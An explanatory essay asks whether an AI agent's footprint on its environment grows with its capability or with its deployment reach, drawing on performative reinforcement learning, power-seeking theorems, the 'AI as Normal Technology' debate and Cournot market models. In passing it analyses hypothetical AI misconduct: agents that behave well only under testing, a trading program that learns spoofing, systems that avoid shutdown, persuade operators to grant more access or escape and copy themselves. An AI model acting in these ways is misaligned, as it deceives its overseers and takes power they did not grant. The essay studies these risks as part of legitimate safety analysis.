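# Does an AI agent's effect on its environment grow with its capability or with how widely it is deployed?

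## What counts as changing the environment

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. Developers usually train agents on past records or in a simulator, and release them expecting the world to keep working as it did in the training material. Sometimes the release itself breaks a pattern that held for years in the data, because people notice the agent and adapt to it. Researchers disagree about whether the size of this effect depends on how capable the agent is or on how much of a market or public it reaches, what its operators let it do, and how directly other people and systems act on its output.

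### The agent and its environment

Suppose a small fund has trained a trading program on ten years of past share prices. Each day at noon the program reads the current price, the morning's price movement and its own holdings. These readings are the *state*, the description of the situation that it uses to decide what to do. It then buys, sells or waits, each of which is an *action*. Its *policy* is the rule that leads from state to action, such as "buy 100 shares if the price has fallen two per cent since the opening". The *environment* is everything outside the program that determines what follows from its actions, including the exchange, the news and all other traders, human or automated.

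The next state is uncertain, so the mathematics describes the environment as a set of probabilities. For each state s and action a, the *transition kernel* P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′. Suppose that in the fund's ten years of data, a two per cent morning fall reversed by the close on 60 days out of 100. The kernel that the program learned then gives a 60 per cent probability of recovery after such a fall. If a recovery brings one euro a share and a further fall costs one euro, buying after a fall earns 20 cents a share on average.

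A Markov decision process, the standard model of choices made in sequence, consists of states, actions, a kernel of transition probabilities and a reward at each step. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents improve by pursuing reward, builds on this model. Mandal (2026) points out in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that the process is static in classic reinforcement learning, meaning that rewards and transition probabilities stay the same while the agent learns.

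### Changing the state and changing the kernel

Almost every action changes the state. When a chess engine moves a knight, it changes the position on the board and must choose its next move from there, but the rules of chess stay the same. The trading program likewise changes the state when it turns cash into shares. Neither change undermines what the programs learned, because their training already covered what happens after a move or a purchase.

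The kernel changes when the same action in the same state starts to have different consequences. For example, other traders may work out that a buyer arrives at noon after every two per cent fall. They buy just before it does and sell in the afternoon, and their selling holds the price down. The noon price looks exactly like those in the program's records, so the program buys as before, but the price now recovers on only 45 days in 100. An average gain of 20 cents a share has become an average loss of 10 cents. The program's *footprint* is how much its deployment changes the transition kernel in this way, not counting any change in the current state.

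A program's footprint includes only the changes the program causes. A new tax on share dealing could also have cut the recovery rate from 60 to 45 per cent, without any contribution from the program. The right comparison is therefore with the same market in the same months without the program, which nobody can observe directly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) make the same distinction in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the machine learning research on this problem. Data can shift for many reasons, and the theory isolates the shift caused by deploying the model.

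*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) applies the idea to agents. In its framework, the possible states and actions stay fixed, but the kernel and the reward depend on the deployed policy π, so P becomes P_π. Such an environment is called a *reactive environment*. For example, a recommender system changes who comes to a platform and how they behave there, and pedestrians and other drivers may behave around a self-driving car in ways its designers did not expect. For the fund, a test on old data measures the policy's value under the old kernel, but the fund will earn the policy's value under P_π. The two values are equal when the footprint is zero.

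An ordinary kernel already lets the environment respond to an *action*. For example, the price may rise after a purchase, and a chess opponent answers each move. The subscript in P_π means that the environment can also respond to the *policy*, the standing habit behind the actions. A grandmaster's reply to a chess engine's knight move is part of the ordinary kernel, but a grandmaster who has studied the engine's published games and prepared a line against it has changed the kernel, even though the rules of chess are the same.

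### The distinction depends on the model

A large buy order tends to push the price up. This counts as a surprise only if the fund's model leaves it out. The simplest way to test a trading program is to replay past prices as if the program's orders had no effect on them, and any push departs from that model. A more careful fund might add a term that raises the price by one cent for every 1,000 shares bought. The push is then an ordinary transition in the model, and a program trained with that term can learn to split its orders.

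The fund could go further and include the other traders' habits in the state. Their adaptation to the program would then count as a change of state, under a larger kernel that stays fixed. An engineer can in principle model any such reaction this way, but needs to know the reaction in advance, and the old data may contain no trace of it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the corresponding problem for predictions. An analyst who knows how outcomes respond to predictions can compare candidate models before releasing any of them, but has to learn that response from data gathered under earlier models. Random variation in the earlier predictions makes this possible. If the earlier model always turned the same inputs into the same smoothly varying prediction, the analyst is no longer guaranteed to learn the response, because the effect of the prediction is hard to separate from the effect of the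 inputs.

The size of an agent's effect depends partly on which responses the model of the environment used in training already covered. Two engineers who start from different models can therefore watch the same market and disagree about whether an agent changed it.

### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, described this problem in 1928. He argued that a widely circulated economic forecast from an authoritative source would set off economic activity that would change the outcome it predicted. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible.

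Grunberg and Modigliani answered this question for prices a generation later in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon answered it for election forecasts the same year. They separated private predictions, which influence nobody, from public ones, which people read and act on, and asked whether a public prediction can still come true. For example, farmers who read a high price forecast plant more wheat, which lowers the price. A simple illustration is R(P) = 9 − P/2, where R(P) is the price in euros that results when the forecaster announces P. A forecast of 8 euros produces a price of 5, and a forecast of 4 produces a price of 7, but a forecast of 6 produces a price of 6, so it comes true. In general, such a self-consistent forecast exists whenever R is continuous and the quantities involved are bounded.

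Even when a correct forecast exists, a forecaster can find it only by knowing R, including how far the farmers believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, observes that forecasters may never learn R. The existence result is also not fully general. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole exchange economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

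Morgenstern also wrote that a monopoly forecast has a different influence from several competing ones. He was already tying the strength of the effect to the forecaster's position, which bears more directly on AI agents.

### Reach, permissions and integration

*Deployment share* is the fraction of the relevant decisions, trades or users that an agent handles. If a million of a company's shares change hands in a day, a program that buys 100 of them has a share of 0.01%. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Digital Platforms, Power and Work* gives the example of a traffic service with millions of drivers, which can shape the traffic it predicts. The predictions of a new competitor with fewer users would have a smaller effect.

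An agent's own share can be misleading when many agents act alike. If a thousand funds run copies of the same trading program, each copy places only a tiny share of the orders, but all the copies place their orders at the same time. *Combined share* counts an agent together with all the others that behave as it does.

Economists have terms for the two ends of this scale. A *price-taker* is too small for its trades to move the price, while a *price-setter* moves the price by trading. The price-taker can therefore plan as though the price were fixed, but the price-setter has to account for its own effect before it trades. Models such as Cournot's, which has a few large producers, describe the many cases in between. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner extend the contrast to digital platforms with *performative power*, the largest average change a firm can cause in a population by changing its algorithm.

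The *action space* is the set of actions the agent is able and permitted to take. A program that may only buy or sell 100 shares has a small action space. Letting it also borrow money and publish opinions about companies makes the action space much larger without changing the program's skill at judging prices. *Integration* is how directly other systems and people act on the agent's output. A program that sends its orders straight to the exchange is more integrated than one that writes a memo for a manager to read.

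Writers on AI safety often group together two factors: how many people an AI system interacts with and how far it is built into other systems. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, covers both with the term "extent of system distribution". It counts this among a system's *affordances*, meaning the resources and opportunities the system has for influencing the world. It helps to separate the two factors when asking what drives an agent's effect on its environment, because a program can be widely used but only loosely connected to other systems, while a rarely used one can control a power station.

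### Two meanings of capability

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of *capability*. In the narrow sense, it means skill at a task when the permitted actions stay the same. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a similar philosophical definition, under which a system has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. For example, a trading program becomes more capable in the narrow sense if it predicts the afternoon price better but still has the same 100 shares to trade.

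The broad sense of capability also includes the ability to find or gain new actions. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of capability. A system's *absolute* capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances, and its *contextual* capabilities are what it can do now with the affordances it has. Its *reachable* capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it is able to obtain. They give the example of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided but could find a calculator if it had web access. A trading program that persuaded its operators to raise its order limit would be using capability in the broad sense to expand the set of actions it can take.

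How much an agent can extend its reach depends on the access it starts with. For example, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that a system cannot communicate by email, however well it writes, unless someone gives it the technical means to send messages. The paper also acknowledges that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access, in which case the narrow and broad senses of changing the environment would no longer coincide.

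*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) uses a still broader definition of capability, which includes autonomy, scalability and tool use, though it treats the consequences as dependent on how organisations and markets adopt a system. Under this definition, the claim that capability produces footprint is partly true by definition, because capability already includes the ability to operate at scale. Patel (2026) describes the same problem in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, and a critic replied that heads of state such as Xi Jinping must then be the most intelligent people alive. What drives footprint is an empirical question only if capability means skill with a fixed set of available actions, and any gain in access is counted separately.

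### The competing claims

The capability claim is that a sufficiently skilled agent will change its environment's transition kernel whatever its initial reach. The deployment claim is that share, action space and integration determine an agent's footprint, so a very capable agent with little of these barely changes the kernel. A third claim is that the factors multiply, so skill adds a great deal to an agent's footprint when its reach is wide and almost nothing when it has hardly any reach.

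The first two resemble well-known positions in the wider debate about AI. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* contrasts people who expect more capable models to become more powerful almost inevitably with people who do not assume this. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, belong to the second group. They think the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. Both camps are mostly concerned with effects on society at large, but a footprint is narrower. For example, a program can make its owner rich or ruin them without changing how the market works.

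Engineers certify an agent against an *uncertainty set*, a fixed range of transition kernels. The resulting *robustness guarantee* is a lower bound on performance that holds for every kernel in that range. If deploying the agent moves the kernel outside the range, the bound no longer applies. Engineers therefore need to know whether greater capability or wider deployment causes the change, so that they know which of the two should prompt recertification.

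## The conceptual arguments on each side

Developers usually test an agent while it is still weak enough to correct, then rely on the results when they make it stronger. One argument for the capability claim is that these tests are a poor guide to what the stronger agent will do.

### A smarter agent searches more policies

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, call it a *context disaster* when an agent behaves well during development but badly afterwards. The argument that growing capability makes this likely has five steps.

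1. An agent chooses, among the policies it can find, the one that best serves its own goal.
2. That goal differs somewhat from what the designers want, because nobody can write down everything they want.
3. A weak agent finds only ordinary policies, and the best of these for its goal also happens to suit the designers.
4. A more capable agent searches a larger set, where the best policy for its goal may be one that the designers never imagined and would reject.
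5. Good behaviour by the weak agent therefore guarantees nothing about the strong one.

Let U measure success at the agent's goal and V success at the designers' goal, with V equal to zero if nobody runs the agent. The weak agent picks the policy π₁ with the highest expected U in a set Π₁, and the expected V of π₁ is above zero. The strong agent applies the same rule to a larger set Π₂ and picks π₂, whose expected V is below zero. The expected U of π₂ is at least as high as that of π₁, so a developer who tracks only U sees steady progress.

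Suppose the fund's trading program may place and cancel orders freely. A weak version learns to buy after prices fall in the morning. A stronger version might discover that placing a large order and cancelling it within a second makes other traders think there is a big buyer. Regulators forbid this trick, known as spoofing, but the program's reward depends only on profit.

In another version of the argument, the agent knows that its developers are testing it. An agent with the right goal passes the test, and so does an agent with the wrong goal that expects the developers to correct it if it fails. If both pass almost every time, a pass provides almost no evidence about which goal the agent has.

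All five steps concern the agent's policy, whereas a footprint is a change in the transition kernel. A chess engine with a mistaken goal could start losing on purpose while the rules and its opponents' habits stayed the same. To support the capability claim, the argument needs a sixth step showing that the newly found policies change how other people and systems respond. Spoofing would do so if other traders noticed the orders, because traders who have been fooled often enough stop trusting large orders. A program limited to 100 shares could search every policy available to it and find none that changes anyone's habits.

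### Keeping options open

The context-disaster argument leaves open which policies a stronger agent would prefer. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, gave a mathematical answer. They represent a highly intelligent agent as one with an optimal policy, meaning a policy that earns the most reward possible, and define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

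POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random, E is the average over reward functions, and V*(s, γ) is the most reward any policy can collect from state s onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for starting in s, which the agent cannot control, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

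For example, if each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can't leave has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward, which averages 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards.

The theorem's argument runs as follows.

1. Fix the states, the actions and the transition kernel, and leave only the reward function open.
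2. Suppose that the options behind one action include a copy of all the options behind another, and some more besides.
3. Take any reward function that makes the narrower action better. Swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that makes the wider action better.
4. Among all the rearrangements of any reward function, therefore, at least as many favour the wider action as the narrower one.
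5. Shutdown is a single dead end, so most reward functions favour avoiding it, at least for an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run.

For example, an agent might choose between one door that leads to a single room and a second door that leads to two rooms, then stay for good in the room it picks. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three rooms, and in four of them the best room is behind the second door. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man. A move that gets the player killed leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes possible, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

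Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers do not choose reward functions at random, so critics can question the counting. Critics can also object that real agents are rarely optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) partly meets that objection by extending the result to slightly suboptimal policies.

Step 1 is the weak point on the question of footprint. The theorem fixes the kernel before the agent acts. Moving towards states with more options changes only the state, so the theorem does not show that a capable agent changes the kernel. Its definition of power even gives some support to the other side. The formula assumes the best possible play, so POWER depends on the agent's position and the actions available there. Any agent in the dead end has a POWER of 1/2, however skilled it is.

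A defender could enlarge the model so that the state includes the program's order limit and the other traders' habits. States with a higher limit would then offer more options, and the theorem would favour policies that lead to them. This gives the agent a motive to extend its reach, meaning its share, action space and integration. But the theorem covers only states the agent can get to, and whether a program with a 100-share limit can do anything to raise it depends on the fund's rules and staff. Turner and colleagues also say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

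Informal versions of the argument often move quickly from an AI's motive for seeking power to its ability to gain it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that a sufficiently capable system might conclude that its best course is to control the resources and people that could interfere with its goals. The economic model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) treats motive and ability separately. Its AI is good at making paperclips and seeks as much power as possible, but starts with no power to take resources from anyone. It has to spend resources to gain power and must take from weaker people before it can challenge stronger ones, so how far it gets depends partly on what it starts with.

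*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) accepts a version of the deployment claim for systems that do not seek power. Such systems may do great harm, but that harm is more easily limited by the power they already have. On this view, the capability claim applies mainly to agents that want more reach and can find a way to get it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes the extreme case as *prepotent* AI, whose deployment would transform the world in a way that no group of humans could stop or reverse. The abilities it lists as possible causes include outperforming the world's scientists and engineers, building further AI systems, and self-replication. The last two are capabilities in the broad sense.

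### Separating capability from power

Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest case for the rival view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They replace the idea of intelligence with capability and power.

1. What matters for AI's impact is power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment".
2. Power comes largely from technology. Modern humans can alter the planet's climate, although their biology differs little from that of ancestors who could not.
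3. Growing capability leads to a loss of human control only if it first gives AI systems a dangerous amount of power.
4. People can prevent this from outside the system, by limiting what it has access to.
5. Capability can therefore keep increasing, as they expect it to, without a matching increase in power.

The outside limits come mostly from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of *least privilege*, a program gets only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers halt a system that crosses a safety threshold, and designers can make actions reversible so that people have time to undo them. The fund's 100-share limit is one such control. Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on keeping power away from AI systems, while people who expect capability to bring power try mainly to give the systems the right goals.

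Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify the environment, so much of step 1 is true by definition. Their definition also covers ordinary changes of state, so it is broader than footprint. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, finds a similar problem with another claim in their essay, that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people working with AI. The reply objects that this credits every improvement in AI to the human and machine together, so no improvement could ever count against the claim.

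Step 4 is the one that could turn out to be false, because it requires people to be able and willing to hold a system's access fixed as the system improves. A system that was very good at persuasion might convince them to give it more access. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that the people being persuaded in existing tests had little at stake, at most giving up a £20 bonus to charity. The 2026 reply says the prediction has already been falsified, and cites a controlled study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than humans in one-to-one debates. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so this is weak evidence about whether a system could persuade an employee to break a security rule. The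 reply also mentions cases that link chatbots to suicides. Those are closer to what the prediction denies, but they involve vulnerable individuals, not trained staff guarding access.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to encourage people to keep the limits, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. *AI is not normal technology* counters that competing companies have reason to accept errors in return for speed.

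The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a case where its optimism might be unwarranted. A single company's agent could control almost every consumer device, and its misbehaviour could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. The danger comes from how widely the agent is deployed, and the essay treats the concentration of power as a bigger problem than the accident. It also considers an agent that escapes from an obscure company and copies itself, but classifies this as a problem of misaligned goals.

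In September 2025 the two authors restated their view in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argued that an AI system cannot remove external limits just by improving its own design. They also distinguished deployment from *diffusion*, which is how much people use a system and what they use it for. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used one on a given day. Deployment share, measured as the fraction of decisions handled, is closer to diffusion than to the number of people with access.

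### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a doctor and co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied to the original essay with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argued that the most aggressive adopters set the pace of change, and that people find general-purpose AI very easy to fit into their work. He cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, even though hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic tool. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Both figures can be right only if "clinical decisions" covers much more than diagnosis. This part of the dispute is about how fast reach grows, and either answer is compatible with the deployment claim.

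Two of Alexander's other points challenge that claim more directly. He suggests that AI companies with superintelligence could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape, in which case a skilled enough system could overcome the outside limits. He also objects to measuring AI's importance by hours of use. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited an estimate that generative AI accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours in the United States. Alexander notes the suspicion, which the US government denied, that officials took the tariff rates announced in April 2025 from a chatbot, which would have required only one session.

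If the tariff story is true, a tiny amount of chatbot use had an enormous effect, which would be a good reason not to measure reach in hours. But the chatbot's answer would have mattered because a government acted on it, and the same answer given to a student would have changed nothing. The effect would have come from integration, which the deployment claim already includes.

The point about red tape is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that Alexander's response "mostly talks past us". He treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a central question. They reply that no improvement in a system's design removes the bottlenecks outside it. But Alexander has in mind a system that helps its owners win over the officials who maintain a bottleneck, which involves more than redesigning the system. The disagreement is again about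 persuasion and access. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

They have since made the measurement of self-improvement part of their research. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) classifies views of AI by how seriously a person takes its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between capability and effect. *Technological determinists* take the potential seriously but give little weight to the bottlenecks, since they expect superintelligence to remove them. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and they want to know how to make the trials faster. If regulators sped up trials, an AI system for finding drugs would have a greater effect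 without becoming more capable.

Other writers fall between the two sides. Patel argues that power comes mostly from the authority and trust that lead many people to cooperate, and observes that physicists do not run the world. *AI is not normal technology* responds that powerful people hire the physicists, and concludes that intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient. This is close to the claim that an agent's effect is its skill multiplied by its reach. *Keep The Future Human* opposes building artificial general intelligence, but counts capable systems that are narrow and very controllable among the least problematic.

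### Three routes from capability to reach

Even if reach determines an agent's footprint, capability may determine its reach.

The simplest route is that better systems win more users. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways, and does not expect a single AI to outthink everyone. Safety has already provided a similar advantage in self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute part of Waymo's lead over its rival Cruise to Waymo's better safety record, because Cruise lost its licence. Economists can also model how much better a system must be to win a given market share.

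Defenders of the deployment claim can fully accept that capability raises an agent's share, and that the larger share changes the environment. But they predict that a program held to 0.01 per cent of trades will have about the same effect on the market after its forecasts improve. Engineers still cannot treat capability and share as independent, because a large gain in capability may be a sign that share is about to grow.

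A capable system may also find actions that nobody listed. Sometimes these are new combinations of permitted steps, such as placing an order and cancelling it. The designers approved each step without foreseeing what the combination could do, so the action space was larger than they thought. This is consistent with the deployment claim, because the size of the action space is one of its factors. But it weakens step 4 of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since people cannot restrict actions they have not thought of.

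The deployment claim is harder to defend if the system gains access that its operators meant to withhold, either by deceiving a person or by breaking a technical barrier. Some of those barriers rely on cryptography, and Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in it. Defenders can still attribute the footprint to the larger action space, but the agent's skill would have partly created that space, and operators could no longer control the footprint by setting permissions. Defenders can accept that capability leads to wider access only where people outside the system actually decide what it can do.

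Finally, each action by a more capable system may have a larger effect, even if the system's share and permissions stay the same. For example, traders who learn that a program is usually right may start to copy its orders, so that each order draws a larger response. In that case, capability directly increases the system's effect, and a strict version of the deployment claim, that capability has no effect of its own, would be false.

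A weaker version of the claim still holds if skill and reach multiply, so that the extra effect of greater skill is proportional to reach. Suppose a small program's orders have lowered the chance of a recovery after a morning fall from 60 to 59.99 per cent. If greater skill doubles the response to each order, the chance falls to 59.98 per cent. If a dominant program had already lowered the chance to 50 per cent, the same doubling would lower it to 40. This version would also fail if a small program with few permissions could cause a large response through skill alone. Its orders might do so if thousands of traders copied them, but the program would then be highly integrated with the market, even if it traded few shares itself.

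## Evidence from economic theory: price-takers and price-setters

Economists have long had to separate a firm's skill (how cheaply it can produce) from its reach (how much of the market it supplies). They can use their models to calculate how much each contributes to the price that everyone else faces.

### Why a small seller takes the price as given

A farmer who grows 10 tonnes of wheat for a market that trades a million tonnes would hardly move the price by withholding the whole crop. The farmer can therefore take the price as given and plant more as long as it exceeds the cost of growing another tonne. Cournot (1838), in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, wrote that competition reaches its limit when any one producer's output could be removed from the total without appreciably changing the price.

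Each tonne the farmer sells affects the price as much as a tonne sold by anyone else. Suppose each additional tonne lowers the price per tonne by a hundredth of a cent. If the farmer already sells ten tonnes, selling one more loses him a tenth of a cent on those ten, while a landowner who already sells 500,000 tonnes loses 50 euros on them by doing the same. This difference makes the farmer a price-taker and the landowner a price-setter. Economists also say that a price-setter has *market power*, as in Syverson's *Macroeconomics and Market Power* (2019).

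### The markup formula

In Cournot's model, a few firms sell an identical good. Each chooses how much to produce, taking the others' output as given, and the price adjusts until buyers take everything produced. Let q be one firm's output, Q the firms' total output, P(Q) the price at which buyers take Q units, and c the firm's cost of producing one more unit. The slope P′(Q) is negative because a larger supply sells only at a lower price.

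1. One more unit brings in P and costs c, so it adds P − c to the firm's profit.
2. The same unit lowers the price by −P′(Q) on the q units that the firm already sells, which costs it −P′(Q) × q.
3. The firm expands while the gain exceeds the loss, and stops where P − c = −P′(Q) × q.
4. Dividing both sides by P, and multiplying and dividing the right side by Q, gives (P − c)/P = (q/Q) × (−P′(Q) × Q/P).

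The left side is the *markup*, the fraction of the price that exceeds the cost. On the right, q/Q is the firm's market share, s. The other factor is 1/ε, where ε is the *elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one per cent. The result is

(P − c)/P = s/ε

With an elasticity of 2, a firm with half the market has a markup of 25 per cent. A firm with 0.01 per cent of the market has a markup of 0.005 per cent, so it sells at almost exactly its cost, as the farmer does. *Firm Heterogeneity, Market Power and Macroeconomic Fragility* (2022) adds that large firms produce less than their productivity alone would imply, because they account for their own effect on the price.

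In the model, demand and the firms' costs jointly determine outputs, shares and the price, so a firm may have a large share because its costs are low. The absence of skill from the right side of the formula therefore doesn't, by itself, support the deployment claim. To find out what skill contributes, one has to change a firm's cost while holding its output fixed.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical market, the price of a crate of mineral water, in euros, is 100 minus the number of crates sold. Each crate costs an established firm 40 euros. If it is the only seller, it maximizes its profit by selling 30 crates at 70 euros each.

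A second firm then enters, and a lower cost represents greater capability. If the newcomer also has a cost of 40, each firm sells 20 crates and the price falls to 60. If its cost is 10, it sells 40 crates, the established firm sells 10, and the price falls to 50. The markup formula holds in each case. At a price of 50 the elasticity is 1, so the newcomer's markup should equal its 80 per cent market share, and it does, because 40 of the 50 euros are profit.

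The fall in price can serve as a measure of the newcomer's effect on the market. In the established firm's records, 30 crates sell for 70 euros each. Once a newcomer is selling 20 crates, the same 30 would sell for only 50 euros each, so the same action has a different consequence. The established firm responds by cutting its output to 20 crates, which raises the price to 60 euros.

Now suppose a licence limits the newcomer to one crate. The established firm sells 29.5 crates and the price is 69.50 euros. The newcomer would sell more if it could, whether its cost is 40 or 10 euros, so its cost does not affect the price. The lower cost does raise its profit on that one crate, from 29.50 to 59.50 euros. Other limits give the following prices.

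| Most the newcomer may sell | Price if its cost is 40 | Price if its cost is 10 | Difference made by skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 crate | 69.5 | 69.5 | 0 |
| 10 crates | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| 20 crates | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 30 crates | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| No limit | 60 | 50 | 10 |

In every row the price is 70 minus half the newcomer's actual output, because the established firm withdraws half a crate for each one that the newcomer adds. The newcomer's cost affects the price only by changing how much it sells. Skill therefore adds nothing to the newcomer's effect on the price until the limit exceeds the 20 crates that the less skilled firm would have sold anyway. This differs a little from skill and reach multiplying, in which case skill would add a small amount at a limit of 10 crates and twice as much at 20.

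Cournot allowed for producers stuck at the limit of their capacity, and they enter his price equation only through their total output. Peltzman (1977) says in *The Gains and Losses from Industrial Concentration* that three clever firms making a thousand cars a week at half of General Motors' unit cost would have a trivial impact on car prices.

The one-crate result supports the deployment claim only as long as someone other than the newcomer controls the licence. In some of the models that Daughety (2008) surveys in *Cournot Competition*, firms choose their own capacity at an earlier stage. A newcomer with low costs would then have reason to build a bigger plant, and its skill would affect the price.

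The effect of skill also depends on how the firms compete. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand objected in 1883 that Cournot's producers would undercut each other's prices. If both have a cost of 40, undercutting drives the price down to 40. A newcomer with a cost of 10 can win every customer by charging slightly less than 40, and charging much less would reduce its profit. The extra skill raises its share of the market from half to 100% but barely changes the price. Strong competition can similarly limit digital platforms, and in theory two rival firms may have no power over their users.

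### Effects that shrink faster than share

A firm with a tenth of the market need not have a tenth of a monopolist's effect. Suppose n firms, each with a cost of 40, sell water in the same market. In Cournot's model the price is then 40 + 60/(n + 1), and adding the last firm lowered it by

60/n − 60/(n + 1) = 60/(n(n + 1))

For n = 2 this is 10 euros, and for n = 10 it is about 0.55 euros. The tenth firm has a fifth of the share that the second firm had on entry, but only about an eighteenth of its effect. This is because the other nine firms together cut their sales by about 4.91 crates when the tenth enters, which offsets most of the roughly 5.45 crates it sells. Once there are many firms, doubling their number halves each firm's share but reduces the effect of the last entrant to about a quarter.

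Buyers would hardly notice the tenth firm, but each of the other nine would lose 9 per cent of its sales. The size of a newcomer's effect therefore depends partly on who is affected. Daughety cites work by Hoernig showing that a new competitor can even raise prices instead of lowering them if the firms' products differ.

Small individual effects can also add up. If one of the ten firms lowers its cost from 40 to 30, the price falls by 0.91 euros, but if all ten do so, it falls by 9.09. Cournot argued similarly that in a market with very many producers, a fall in one producer's costs leaves the price unchanged and that producer gains, whereas a fall in everyone's costs may lower the price so far that each of them earns less than before.

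The ten firms might, for example, plan production with copies of the same software, and an update might cut costs at all ten at once. Each copy handles 10 per cent of sales, and together they handle all sales. A developer who tested the update at one firm would see about a tenth of its eventual effect on the price.

Copies that restricted output together would raise the price. Acting independently, the ten firms sell at about 45 euros. If they agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would charge 70, as the established firm did when it was alone. Cournot thought that such an agreement would not last without a formal commitment, since each producer could gain for a while by breaking it.

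### Where market share comes from

When nothing limits output, the price in Cournot's model depends on the firms' combined costs. Daughety reports that, with constant unit costs, redistributing those costs among the firms leaves total output unchanged, provided all the firms keep producing. For example, two firms with unit costs of 10 and 40 produce the same price, 50, as two firms with unit costs of 25 each. The largest market share is 80 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second, so share alone does not determine the price. Syverson similarly criticises economists who use *concentration*, the share of a market held by its largest firms, to measure how competitive the market is, because concentration results from competition and so cannot be treated as a basic cause.

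The UCLA economist Harold Demsetz argued that efficient firms become large. According to Essential Scholars' *Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023), the idea began with a remark he heard at the University of Chicago that General Motors, then by far the largest American car maker, was the only company making money in the car industry. He reasoned that if this was true, the high profits in industries with a few big firms came from those firms' better performance, not from concentration itself.

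Demsetz (1973), in *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy*, tested this by comparing the rates of return of large and small firms. According to Peltzman's summary, Demsetz found no difference in industries with low concentration, but in highly concentrated industries the large firms earned higher returns. If the large firms had merely kept prices high, small firms selling at the same prices should have done well too. Demsetz concluded that the large firms had become large because their costs were lower.

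Peltzman accepted that costs were important but thought the test did not rule out another explanation. Efficient firms might grow large and then collude to keep prices up, which would allow small, inefficient firms to survive on ordinary returns. He estimated that in 165 American manufacturing industries between 1947 and 1967, a typical increase in concentration, in which the four largest firms gained 8.8 percentage points of the market, was accompanied by an 8 per cent fall in unit costs and a 5.6 per cent fall in prices. On these figures, the gain in efficiency outweighed any increase in market power, although the firms kept part of the saving. Peltzman left open how much of the efficiency came before the growth and how much resulted from it.

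If Demsetz was right, more skilled firms gain larger market shares, which defenders of the deployment claim can accept. But firms can also gain or keep a large share for reasons that have little to do with skill. For example, a government that licenses only one supplier gives that firm the whole market, whatever the firm's costs. Equitable Growth's *Market power in the U.S. economy today* lists government restraints on competition among the reasons for concern about market power, along with mergers between rivals and the exclusion of competitors.

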